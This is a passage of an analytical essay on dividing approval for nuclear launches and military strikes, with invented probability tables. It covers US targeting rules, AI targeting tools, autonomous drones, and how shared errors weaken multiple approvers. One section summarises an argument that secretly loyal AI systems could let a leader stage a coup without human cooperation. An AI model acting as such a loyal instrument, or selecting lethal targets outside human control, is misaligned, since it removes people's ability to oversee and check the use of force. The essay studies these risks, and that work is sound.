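Each device that makes an unauthorised launch harder could also hinder an authorised one. According to the Department of Defense, people who work with US nuclear weapons refer to the "always/never rule", under which the weapons must always work when they are supposed to and never detonate otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called these demands a dilemma. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993, quoted in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*), Scott Sagan argues that political leaders had asked military commands to do the impossible. The forces had to be ready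 to strike at any moment, even after a devastating attack, without ever having a serious accident or an unauthorised use.

A k-of-n rule can ease the dilemma. The table uses invented numbers for five crews. Each has a 30% chance of being dead, cut off or unwilling when a real order comes, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to launch without an order. The table leaves out the crews' power to block one another.

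| Votes required | An ordered launch succeeds | An unordered launch succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.8% | 1 in 200 |
| Two of five | 96.9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Three of five | 83.7% | 1 in 100 million |
| All five | 16.8% | 1 in a million billion |

Moving from one vote to two makes a rogue launch about 500 times less likely and lowers reliability by only three percentage points. This excellent tradeoff helps explain why requiring two votes is attractive. The last entries in the right-hand column aren't believable, because a single forged order could fool every crew at once.

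Having more crews doesn't help if the president is dead or out of contact. *Pre-delegation* addresses this by authorizing commanders in advance to fire when they can't reach the normal approvers or have too little time to ask. Declassified records show that President Eisenhower gave some senior US commanders this authority in the late 1950s.

Pre-delegation replaces a single decision-maker with several, any of whom can decide to launch. If ten commanders each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of wrongly concluding that the conditions for launch had been met, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 1% a year. These conditions are hard to check in a crisis because a broken radio link and a destroyed capital can look the same from a distant headquarters.

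If a weapon has a coded lock, a commander with pre-delegated authority can't use it when only his superiors hold the code. A government that wants pre-delegation to work must therefore distribute codes in advance, which gives up some of the locks' protection against unauthorized use. As a compromise, it could use secret sharing to split a code among five commanders so that any three could reconstruct it together. But those three would have to reach one another after an attack that had cut them off from the president.

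### What happened on submarine B-59

In the most famous case of one officer preventing a nuclear launch, the crew was out of contact with its superiors. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships were trying to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. According to *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021), the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Soviet procedures required three top officers to consent, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to surface and wait for orders from Moscow.

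US Navy records document the pursuit, the small explosive charges that the ships dropped as signals, and the submarine's surfacing. The evidence that Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied is weaker. It comes from people's memories decades later, chiefly those of Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on board, whose account became widely known in 2002. Some other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky gave the order. Arkhipov may well have calmed his captain, but how close the crew came to firing is uncertain.

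The formal rule is uncertain too. Scouras writes that three officers had to consent, but also that a launch would have lacked higher authorisation. If Moscow's permission was necessary, the officers' consent alone would not have made a launch legitimate. Their consent might have been an extra safeguard on carrying out an order from Moscow, much like the two keys in a Minuteman centre. Or it might have been a practice specific to B-59, where Arkhipov was present as chief of staff of the submarine group. In the usual account, the other boats needed only two officers to agree, so B-59 would have had a third approver only by chance.

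If the story is broadly true, Arkhipov had no message to authenticate, so he judged the situation himself, which a Minuteman crew isn't there to do. He did so even though he heard the same explosions as Savitsky and was just as cut off from Moscow. He prevailed by persuasion, and nobody knows whether a refusal alone would have stopped a determined captain. A lock whose code only Moscow held would have been a more dependable safeguard, because it would have worked even if all three officers had wanted to fire.

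### The president decides alone

None of these safeguards applies to a president who gives an order that appears lawful and follows the proper procedure. The president may consult military advisers, but they must then transmit and implement the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). The Congressional Research Service (2021) adds that the president identifies himself to Pentagon officials with codes unique to him. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, would join a conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed". But the president doesn't need the chairman's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

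One partial exception is that officers may, in principle, refuse an illegal order. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, has noted that military law binds them to follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority. In practice, only the few people who talk to the president are in a position to question whether a launch order is legal, because a crew that receives a coded message can verify its source but knows little about the reasons for it.

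In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that two officials certify a president's order to use nuclear weapons. The secretary of defense would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. They meant this mainly for a decision to use nuclear weapons first, so that the president could still respond quickly to an attack. The attorney general would have to exercise judgement, but only about whether the strike was legal, not whether it was wise.

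The most obvious objection to certification is that it would slow a launch. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* describes a system that prioritises speed in carrying out the president's decision. Critics worry that a president who acts on a warning from satellites and radars may have only minutes to decide. Defenders reply that US forces could survive a first strike, so the president need not launch before the missiles land. That reply weakens the case against certification, because a president who can wait also has time to ask the attorney general. The objection is weaker still for first use, when no missiles are yet in the air, except perhaps when an enemy seems about to attack.

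A better objection is that the requirement could weaken deterrence. The United States has long threatened to use nuclear weapons first, if necessary, to defend its allies. An enemy who thought the attorney general might refuse could take that threat less seriously. The effect could be small, since the enemy already can't be sure that a president would risk American cities for an ally, and would be taking a large risk by counting on a refusal. But nobody can measure the effect, and a small loss of deterrence might matter more than a small reduction in the risk of a reckless order.

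Opponents also argue that Congress can't make the commander-in-chief's orders depend on the consent of his own subordinates. The strength of that argument depends on where the president's sole authority to launch comes from. The Congressional Research Service calls it inherent in the president's constitutional role. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, first codified in 1948, and describes the Constitution as its often-cited legal basis. If it is mostly tradition, a president could adopt certification by directive without any constitutional problem, but that president or a later one could drop it just as easily, even on the day he wanted to launch.

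The two certifying officials would also owe their jobs to the person they were checking. In October 1973, President Nixon wanted to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. His attorney general resigned rather than do it, the deputy refused too, and the third official in line carried out the order. If each official independently had a 70% chance of refusing an improper order, a president who could ask only one official would get his way 30% of the time, while a president who could ask three in turn would get his way about 66% of the time. The refusals would still delay him and attract attention, and both effects could matter a good deal during a crisis.

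Members of Congress are approvers whom the president can't appoint or dismiss. A Congressional Research Service memorandum examines bills, introduced in 2016 and again in the next Congress, that would have barred first use unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised such a strike. *Unchecked and Unbalanced*, a study of US launch authority, discusses congressional approval of first use as a possible reform. Such approval would be much more independent than certification, but also much slower and harder to keep secret.

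### Does needing many people restrain a leader?

A leader who wants to abuse armed force has usually needed many other people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but troops did not storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this restraint. If automated forces can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer has to persuade people to do it. He needs only AI systems loyal to him, perhaps secretly, or exclusive access to the most capable ones.

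The argument is strong for coups, which have needed large numbers of people to act in public over hours or days. It is weaker for nuclear launches, where the state has already tried to remove the human restraint. The reliability program screens out people who might launch without an order, but Wiese reports that it also screens out those "less likely to turn keys when ordered". The 2-of-5 rule limits the effect of a refusal, since any two of the five crews are enough to launch. In the table, if each crew fails to act on a real order 30% of the time, the launch still goes ahead almost 97% of the time, whether the crews fail because they are dead or because they object on moral grounds. Several centres can also override one that tries to block an authorised launch. Replacing these crews with machines would therefore remove less restraint than their number suggests.

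How well a group of approvers restrains a leader depends mostly on who chose them. Suppose an unlawful order needs approval from ten officials, each of whom would independently refuse it 30% of the time. The order would get through only 2.8% of the time. But if there is an 80% chance that the leader has filled all ten posts with loyalists who never refuse, it would get through about 81% of the time. Requiring a hundred officials would not bring that below 80%. Having one approver whom the leader didn't choose and couldn't dismiss would be far more useful.

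Requiring two targeting programs to approve a strike gives no protection against a leader who can have both rewritten. But human soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders, and a program that reliably rejected unlawful ones could restrain a leader better than they do, provided no one person could change it. The two-person rule for warheads offers a model because it covers maintenance as well as launching. With software, though, the second person would have to understand the code well enough to notice what the first had changed.

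## How approval is divided in air and drone strikes

The approvers of an air or drone strike judge the strike themselves, unlike a missile crew, which confirms an order that someone else has already judged. Armed forces divide this work among specialists who each see a different part of the evidence. Only one approver may therefore be in a position to recognise some mistakes, so a long list of approvers can give less protection than it seems to.

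### From nomination to release

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO handles targets it knows about in advance, a process the military calls deliberate targeting. Suppose an enemy army keeps rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. NATO's governing council must already have approved that type of target. An intelligence analyst then locates the warehouse, describes it and works out what it contributes to the enemy's operations. Other staff check whether the analyst's sources are accurate and current.

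A validation review determines whether the warehouse is a lawful target and whether attacking it would fit the *rules of engagement*, a force's instructions on when it may fire. Planners choose a weapon, estimate how many civilians it would harm and judge whether that harm would be excessive. The joint force commander approves a ranked list of targets, which amounts to an order to attack them. Just before releasing the weapon, the aircrew must make a *positive identification*, confirming that the building in front of them is the one on the list.

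Practice varies between countries, but in most Western forces the powers are roughly these:

| Person | Mainly sees | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Footage, intercepts, informants' reports | Can decline to nominate a target, but can't approve one |
| Planner who estimates civilian harm | Maps, weapon data, likely number of people nearby | Advises, though a high estimate may send the decision to a more senior commander |
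| Legal adviser | The target file and the harm estimate | Advises |
| Commander | A summary of the file and the advice | Approves or refuses |
| Aircrew | Live sensor pictures and the coordinates | Can refuse to release the weapon |

Once the warehouse is on the list, only the commander and the aircrew have a real veto. A commander may overrule the lawyer, but he takes a personal legal risk by doing so, and probably few do it lightly. In a coalition, a government can also forbid its aircraft to take part, but this stops the strike only if no other country will fly it.

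The aircrew are the last people who can veto the strike, but they have the least background on the target. They might notice a school bus at the gate that nobody knew about when the commander signed, but they can't tell from the air whether the warehouse still holds rockets.

### What verifying a target involves

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Sari divides this duty into four elements:

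1. Information gathering. Someone collects evidence about the warehouse and its surroundings, such as footage of soldiers unloading crates.
2. Reliability assessment. Someone asks whether the footage is recent, whether the informant is honest and whether the enemy staged the scene.
3. Legal characterisation. Someone decides whether, on those facts, the warehouse is a military objective that the law allows them to attack.
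4. Individuation. Someone confirms that the building the weapon will hit is the building the evidence concerns.

NATO's targeting process involves four tasks, and no stage covers all of them. Analysts gather most of the information, quality-control staff test its reliability, the validation review settles the target's legal status, and the aircrew finish identifying the specific person or object to be struck.

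This division limits how much protection the approvers give as a group. Suppose each of four specialists checks only his own element and misses 10% of the mistakes in it. If all four independently checked everything, a bad target would get past them once in 10,000 times. But because only one of them checks informants, a dishonest informant's report gets past the group 10% of the time. Real checks overlap more. Sari, for instance, describes the commander's approval as a second legal gate, so two people have a chance to notice a mistaken legal classification.

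The elements also happen at different times. Validation can come weeks before the attack, and the reviewers judge the target from its file. A British military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a lawful target once the unit moves elsewhere. Danish and Norwegian manuals therefore require forces to keep reassessing targets already on an approved list. The aircrew checks the target last but may not catch such a change. Sari cites the scholar Merel Ekelhof's warning that a crew can sometimes make a formally valid positive identification from a single intelligence source that doesn't show whether the target is lawful.

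Approvers may also mean different things when they say yes. According to Sari, the British manual gives a target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial", the Norwegian one requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, and France and Spain demand "reasonable certainty". An officer who applied the Norwegian test literally could approve a warehouse that he thought 45% likely to be civilian. A French colleague who was nearly sure might sign the same form, and the commander couldn't tell the difference from their signatures. Sari prefers a standard that varies with the military advantage and the risk of a mistake. That seems right in principle, but it makes it more important for approvers to write down how sure they are.

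### An American rule for killing suspected terrorists

In 2013 the Obama administration wrote down a rule that required several agencies to consider whether the United States should kill a particular person. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) applied outside the United States and "areas of active hostilities", roughly the recognised war zones. The president first approved an agency's general plan for operations, including its aims, its legal basis and how long it would last. To add a named person, officials went through these steps:

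1. The agency that wanted to carry out the strike wrote a profile of the person, which had to mention gaps and contradictions in the intelligence.
2. The agency's chief lawyer reviewed whether the strike would be lawful and consulted lawyers at the White House and the Justice Department.
3. The National Counterterrorism Center, which pools intelligence from several agencies, wrote its own assessment. A working group of counterterrorism officials looked for missing material.
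4. Deputies from eight departments and agencies discussed the case, including any credible information that cast doubt on it.
5. The heads of those bodies, known as principals, gave their final positions.
6. If the relevant principals agreed unanimously, the head of the nominating agency could approve the killing. He first had to notify the president and hear back that the president knew.

The president decided if the principals disagreed and the nominating agency still wanted to go ahead, or if the person was American. So the principals had to be unanimous only when a strike was approved without the president. A secretary of state who objected couldn't block a strike, but it could then go ahead only if the president approved it himself.

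If eight independent principals had the accuracy used in the earlier examples, each approving 95% of good nominations and 10% of bad ones, they would unanimously approve about 66% of the good ones and almost none of the bad. If the agencies persisted, nearly every bad nomination would reach the president, and the process would be about as accurate as he was, though he would know that his officials disagreed and why.

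Approval added a name to a list but didn't authorize the release of a weapon. At the time of the strike, the agency still needed "near certainty" that the person was there and that no non-combatants would be hurt, and it had to judge that capture wasn't feasible. Officials reviewed the names every year, and any department in the deputies' discussion could propose removing one. When an opportunity was brief, an agency could ask the president to let it depart from its approved plan. The president still had to approve the change, but White House staff would consult other agencies only as time permitted.

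Congress received notice of new plans and completed strikes, but none of its members was an approver. The Pentagon also had to explain the process to congressional committees, which it did in its *Report on Process of Determining Targets of Lethal or Capture Operations*.

### How later presidents changed the rule

President Trump's administration replaced these procedures with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). The main change was that senior officials could approve a whole campaign of strikes without approving each name. Agencies now proposed "operating principles" for their strikes, setting out the intended targets, the expected pace of operations and how far down the agency would delegate approval. The president had to approve if the terrorist group was new to the list, and in some other cases that remain partly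 secret. Otherwise the deputies could give final agreement, and disagreements went to more senior officials. The near-certainty standard for sparing non-combatants remained.

President Biden's 2022 *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* returned approval to the president, who approved each named person and a plan for each country. Strikes on anyone else needed a special exception from him, either in the country plan or case by case. Kokotakis (2023) summarises this as a requirement to get the president's permission for strikes outside conventional war zones, though he could give it well in advance. An approved name normally stayed valid until the next annual review. In an emergency, an agency head could ask for a faster review by the president.

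Biden's rule required the president's approval in every case it covered, but it made the cabinet's review optional by letting his national security staff send him names without asking the principals. In 2013, a strike could go ahead without a presidential decision only if the principals agreed unanimously. Just Security's *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* notes that Biden's rule didn't apply in Iraq or Syria, or to strikes in defence of US forces.

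In February 2025 the authority to approve strikes moved down the chain of command again. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that relaxed limits on commanders and widened the range of people they could target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes* reported that commanders could carry out strikes without case-by-case approval from Washington. According to an official cited in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025), the targets must already have an official terrorist designation. A designation does little to establish whether the man in a particular car belongs to the designated group, so the officers in the field would have to decide that themselves.

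The wars, the targets and the other standards changed at the same time as these rules, so it would be hard to work out how many wrongful strikes each rule prevented.

### Where AI enters the chain

Software can now help at nearly every stage, though Sari finds that no existing system fully automates target selection. Project Maven, a US program, searches drone video and satellite images for objects of interest. Israel's Habsora system suggests targets by comparing sources, for example by checking that a suspicious phone is at a particular address. Israel's Lavender suggested people as targets at about the same stage. Anduril's Lattice combines data from many sensors to detect, classify and track objects. Militaries reportedly also use AI tools to rank targets. Quality control is harder to automate because it is hard to reduce judgments about an informant's credibility to a formula.

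The validation review, the legal adviser, the commander and the aircrew all remain in place after these tools arrive, but their roles may change a good deal. Sari notes that some tools inform a decision the operator still has to make, while others may leave the operator only to confirm the result. An analyst who receives an alert from Habsora might confirm that the phone is at the address but learn little about whether its owner is a fighter. If the lawyer and commander took his confirmation to cover both points, nobody would have checked the owner's status.

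Weapons that find their own targets change the approval chain more, because people give most of their approval before launch. The Israeli Harpy is a drone that circles over an area, searches for radar signals that match its library of enemy air defences and dives on the radar emitting them. People decide beforehand that enemy radars are lawful targets and how close a match the weapon needs. The Harpy then gathers some of the information, tests the match and picks out the specific radar to attack. This delegates fairly little to the weapon, because the signal it searches for is also what makes the radar a target.

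The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, can recognise targets by their appearance. In normal use, a person assigns a target to each bomb. Sari considers what would happen if such a weapon searched an area for several types of vehicle and chose among those it found. The weapon would identify a rocket launcher by its typical features, which a lorry carrying pipes might share.

Nobody can finish the estimate of civilian harm until they know which vehicle the weapon will hit and who is nearby. Sari identifies three ways around this. The weapon could send pictures back to a person, which is slow. It could judge the harm itself, which current AI can't do well enough. Or its designers could make it break off whenever it detects something civilian near the target, which would leave it unable to attack in many places. The last option seems the most promising for a weapon with an unreliable link, because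 the program could only call off an attack, so a false alarm would make the weapon miss a target rather than kill civilians.

### What approval costs in time

Every approval takes time, and a target that escapes while officers deliberate counts as a wrongful refusal if the attack was proper. Suppose the steps take the following times, which are invented, and happen one after another:

| Step | Minutes |
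|---|---|
| Analyst identifies the target | 6 |
| Second analyst reviews the identification | 4 |
| Planner estimates civilian harm | 8 |
| Legal adviser reviews the file | 4 |
| Commander decides | 3 |
| Aircrew confirm the target and release | 2 |
| Total | 27 |

A 27-minute delay does not matter for the warehouse, because it will still be there tomorrow. The planners could add three more approvers and wait overnight.

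Approval works differently for a target that appears at short notice, such as a truck carrying a rocket launcher. Soldiers call attacking such a target *dynamic targeting*. According to Sari, one person with authority to engage then takes the decisions that a validation review and a senior commander would otherwise take separately. Suppose the truck stays in view for 20 more minutes on average and is equally likely to reach cover at any moment. The chance that it is still in view after $t$ minutes is $e^{-t/20}$, which gives 26% after 27 minutes. If the second analyst works while the planner estimates the harm, the total falls to 23 minutes and the chance rises to 32%. If instead the commander has to ask Washington and waits another half hour, the total rises to 57 minutes and the chance falls to 6%.

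Advance approval helps a lot here. If officers had already approved attacks on rocket launchers along an empty stretch of that road, only the first analyst and the aircrew would still have to act. They would need 8 minutes, and the truck would still be in view 67% of the time. But the commander and lawyer would have approved attacks on a kind of vehicle in a particular place, and nobody would have double-checked that this truck was a rocket launcher.

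Delay can change how many approvers are worth having. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, adding a second approver was worthwhile if a wrongful strike was more than about 2.1 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If he needs five minutes and the target is this truck, about 22% of the strikes that both officers approve come too late. Adding him now means losing 198 rightful strikes instead of 38, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful strike is more than about 11 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Most commanders who care about civilians would probably still want him, but the case for a third or fourth approver becomes much weaker.

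The extra minutes often have some benefit, which this calculation leaves out. A drone can follow the truck while the officers talk, and its crew may see the driver unload vegetables. If the truck reaches cover, it may come out again. Waiting is most useful when someone keeps watching the target and the approvers get the new information.

Defence against missiles leaves no time for these approvals. An anti-ship missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears on radar 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, therefore searches, tracks, fires and checks the result with no operator input during the engagement. People approve its use by choosing when and where to switch it on. That is reasonable on a ship at sea, where nearly anything approaching that fast is a weapon, but would be much less so beside a busy airport.

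### When the approver can't be reached

If a drone loses its link to the people who must approve an attack, it can wait, abort or carry on under authority granted earlier. A drone that waits must eventually abort or carry on, because its fuel runs out.

The choice has a large effect. On its own, the recognition program from the earlier example accepts 30% of bad targets and 90% of good ones. If a careful human must also approve, those rates fall to 3% and 85.5%. Suppose jamming cuts the link on 40% of flights.

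| If the link fails | Bad targets attacked | Good targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| The drone aborts | 1.8% | 51.3% |
| The drone carries on | 13.8% | 87.3% |

Letting the drone carry on recovers most of the good attacks but makes bad ones more than seven times as common. An enemy with a jammer can also protect himself if the drone is set to abort, or remove the human check if it is set to carry on, perhaps over a town full of people. In Ukraine, AI-guided drones can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

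A human operator who loses contact may fire without approval. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. According to Iran's official investigation, the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign it, so the airliner seemed to be coming from a different direction. The operator tried to report the target, but his message didn't reach the coordination centre. He judged the aircraft a threat and fired without an answer, then fired again about 30 seconds later. Ukraine and Canada have criticised Iran's account as incomplete.

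By that account, an operator who couldn't reach the centre was supposed to wait and was not allowed to fire. But nothing in the launcher enforced this, so one man could fire on a mistaken judgement. A coded lock like those on nuclear weapons would have saved the airliner, but it would also have disabled the unit whenever an attacker cut its communications, which is one of the first things an attacker would try.

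An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. If so, the operator was rushed because he had mistaken an airliner for a cruise missile. A cruise missile would have left him very little time, but the airliner was climbing away from the airport and waiting would have done no harm. An approver who misidentifies a target may therefore skip the check that would have corrected the mistake.

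### The Zaporizhzhia strike

No approver could have intervened in the final moments of the Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that forensic analysis found no link to an operator and that the drone steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. He says people had programmed it to destroy propane tanks, but that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

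This differs from the account by Ukrainian officials and specialists, described earlier, in which people sent the drone to the station and the drone's software apparently selected the tanks. If Castellanos-Jankiewicz is right, people chose the type of object and the drone hit something else by accident. His article is an opinion piece that relies on press reports, and Russia hasn't publicly confirmed either version, so the software's role in selecting the target is uncertain.

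The two versions point to different remedies. If the software chose badly, a person watching through a camera might have stopped the strike, but if the drone clipped a building in its last seconds, he would probably have been too late. In both versions, the Russians could have estimated the civilian harm before launch. A petrol station is a fixed site, and one in a city usually has people at it, so a legal adviser with a map could have objected before the drone took off. The approvals before launch may therefore have failed first, although the lack of a human at the end gets most of the attention.

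### The argument over fewer approvals

The military case for fewer approvals is mainly about speed. The official who spoke to Air Force Times said military leaders felt that the Biden administration's involvement in approving strikes had slowed attacks on targets that soon disappear. A National Security Council spokesman told the Washington Examiner (*Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes*, 2025) that the Trump administration wouldn't tolerate "Biden-era bureaucracy" that kept soldiers from doing their job. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North America, who told the Senate in 2020 that people should supervise some systems instead of approving each action, so that decisions happen "at the speed of relevance". Delay can also lead to civilian deaths, since a rocket launcher that gets away may fire on a town that evening.

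In 2026, UK defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's summary of a *Financial Times* report. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were debating similar changes. British Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge, whom DiNapoli quotes, had earlier said that a human at the end of the chain should make the last assessment of whether the expected harm is proportionate.

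The official's remark is a weak argument by itself, because Britain has a duty to verify its targets even if its enemy ignores civilian deaths. The enemy's disregard for civilians puts Britain at a disadvantage only where requiring human approval slows an attack or makes it fail. That is clearly the case in defence against missiles and often the case for drones under jamming, but not for strikes on warehouses and petrol stations.

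Humanitarian critics argue that fewer approvals leave nobody accountable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if his drone kills unpredictably while out of contact. He also describes a case in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, probably the first such deaths. The drones' maker said that his side just launched them and knew that "everything will be dead" in the chosen area. An officer could responsibly approve such an attack in advance on a stretch of front line with no civilians, but not in a town, where the approval would cover whoever happened to be there.

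The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, holds that people, not machines, must judge whether an attack is lawful. Sari argues that nobody can fully verify a target before launch if the weapon has yet to find it. If both are right, a person must often see the target after the weapon has found it, which requires a working communications link. In that case, Britain couldn't have both drones that search for targets while their communications are jammed and a human judgement on each target. The exception is targets such as enemy radars, where finding the right kind of object nearly settles whether it is lawful to attack.

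## Why several approvers make the same mistake

The rates in the earlier tables apply to independent approvers. In practice, officers often work from the same pictures, records and advice, so extra approvers help much less than $a^n$ suggests. After the first two or three, they hardly help.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Suppose three officers must agree that the truck on the country road carries a rocket launcher. They could all go wrong together in several ways:

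- They watch the same video. If a load of pipes looks like launch tubes from the drone's angle, it looks like launch tubes on all three screens.
- They consult the same database. An old entry lists the farm beside the road as a rocket depot, and everyone who looks it up takes this as confirmation.
- They see the same machine recommendation. A program has drawn a red box around the truck before any of them looks at it.
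- They had the same training. All three learned to recognise launchers from one set of photographs, and none of the photographs showed a pipe lorry.
- They inherit a label. The analyst types "launcher" in the file, and everyone after him discusses when and how to hit the launcher.

An inherited label is especially misleading because people may count it more than once. In the earlier example, where four in five proposed strikes are good, one careful approval raises the odds that a strike is good from 4:1 to 38:1, and a second independent approval raises them to 361:1. If the second officer just copied the analyst's label, the odds are still 38:1, but a commander who sees two signatures may act as though they were 361:1.

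In the experiments described in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it, and carried the bias over to more ambiguous cases. Officers who trained with the same faulty recognition program might therefore repeat its mistakes even if they each checked a target without it.

Sources that look separate can also make the same mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. The snipers and gunners may have seen people moving and taken them for the enemy because everyone was expecting the enemy. In that case, the three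 reports gave him only one reason to think the movement was hostile.

### How much a common cause costs

A simple model divides each approver's mistakes into two kinds. A share $b$ of wrongful approvals comes from a common cause that fools everyone, and the rest are the approver's own. If each approver wrongly approves a bad proposal with probability $a$, then $n$ approvers who must all agree let one through with a probability of roughly

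$$ba + \big((1-b)a\big)^n$$

The first term is the chance that a common cause fools all the approvers, and it doesn't contain $n$. The second is the chance that they all make separate mistakes at once. Engineers use a similar model for backup pumps and valves, which can fail together if, for example, they come from the same faulty batch. The formula is approximate because it ignores the small overlap between the two kinds of mistake.

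With $a = 0.10$, the results are:

| Approvers who must agree | No common cause | $b = 0.1$ | $b = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Three | 0.1% | 1.07% | 3.03% |
| Five | 0.001% | 1.00% | 3.00% |

When 30% of mistakes are shared, adding approvers cannot bring the error rate below 3%. Two approvers who share 10% of their mistakes do better than a hundred who share 30%. A planner with money for one improvement should therefore usually give the second officer a different source of information rather than hire a third officer.

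Shared mistakes also make each extra approver less useful. Without them, a third approver is worth adding if a wrongful strike is more than about 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. With $b = 0.3$, the third approver prevents about 0.9 wrongful strikes per 1,000 proposals instead of 1.8, but still blocks 36 rightful ones, so the break-even ratio rises to about 40. For a fourth approver, the ratio rises from about 190 to more than 500.

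Testing officers one at a time can't reveal $b$, so it is easy to overlook. Each officer approves 10% of bad proposals whether or not their mistakes are shared. Shared mistakes only change how often the officers are wrong about the same proposal. If two officers each approve 10% of the bad proposals in an exercise, and 3.5% are approved by both, something is misleading them both.

The model is crude, since a real common cause rarely misleads every approver. One officer may notice the pipes in a video that misleads the others. When a common cause misleads most approvers but not all, adding approvers keeps reducing the error, but much more slowly than $a^n$ implies.

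### When more agreement is weaker evidence

A shared cause of error can also make a long run of approvals less convincing than a short one. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this with a "hidden failure state", a rare condition in which a test gives the same answer whatever the truth is.

Their model can be applied to the officers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the approval process has broken down and passes everything, perhaps because a general has let it be known that he wants no refusals. Otherwise the officers are independent, with $a = 0.10$ and $c = 0.95$. The strength of the evidence from $n$ unanimous approvals is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely a good proposal is to get them than a bad one:

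$$L(n) = \frac{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.95^n}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.10^n}$$

| Unanimous approvals | Likelihood ratio if the process never fails | With a 1% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| Two | 90 | 45 |
| Three | 857 | 78 |
| Four | 8,145 | 81 |
| Five | 77,378 | 78 |
| Ten | 6 billion | 60 |

Unanimous approval is the strongest evidence that a proposal is good when there are four approvers. By that point, nearly every bad proposal that passes does so because the process has failed, so adding approvers leaves the chance of a bad proposal passing at about 1%. The chance of a good proposal passing keeps falling, because each honest officer refuses 5% of good proposals, and ten of them all approve a good one only about 60% of the time. Ten approvals in a row are a little suspicious, since at least one honest officer would often have refused.

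Given 200 bad proposals and 800 good ones, a group of four officers and a group of ten both approve about two of the bad ones. But the four approve about 653 of the good ones and the ten only about 482, so a larger share of the strikes that the ten approve is wrongful. If honest officers never refused a good proposal, the paradox would disappear and the ratio would climb steadily towards 100.

The model also supports the idea behind the Talmudic rule, which Gunn and colleagues also discuss, that one dissent can make the other votes more credible. With three or four officers, unanimous approval is still stronger evidence than a vote with one refusal. With five officers, four approvals and one refusal have a likelihood ratio of about 450, compared with 78 for five approvals. The difference is this large only because the model assumes that every officer approves when the shared failure occurs.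 In practice, an officer about to retire might well refuse even if the general wanted no refusals.

Gunn and colleagues calculate the effect for police line-ups, using published error rates for eyewitnesses. They assume that 1% of line-ups are biased so that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If half of suspects are guilty, confidence in the suspect's guilt starts to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

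They also find the same kind of floor as in the common-cause formula in a computer test for prime numbers. Each round of the test wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so $k$ rounds should wrongly accept one with probability at most $4^{-k}$. But a memory error could make the program accept everything. If that has happened with probability $p_f$, the error rate is

$$4^{-k}(1-p_f) + p_f$$

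which is never less than $p_f$, however many rounds the program runs. Programmers can lower this floor by using memory that corrects its own errors, just as a military can lower it by finding and repairing whatever misleads all its officers.

### Groups that receive one machine recommendation

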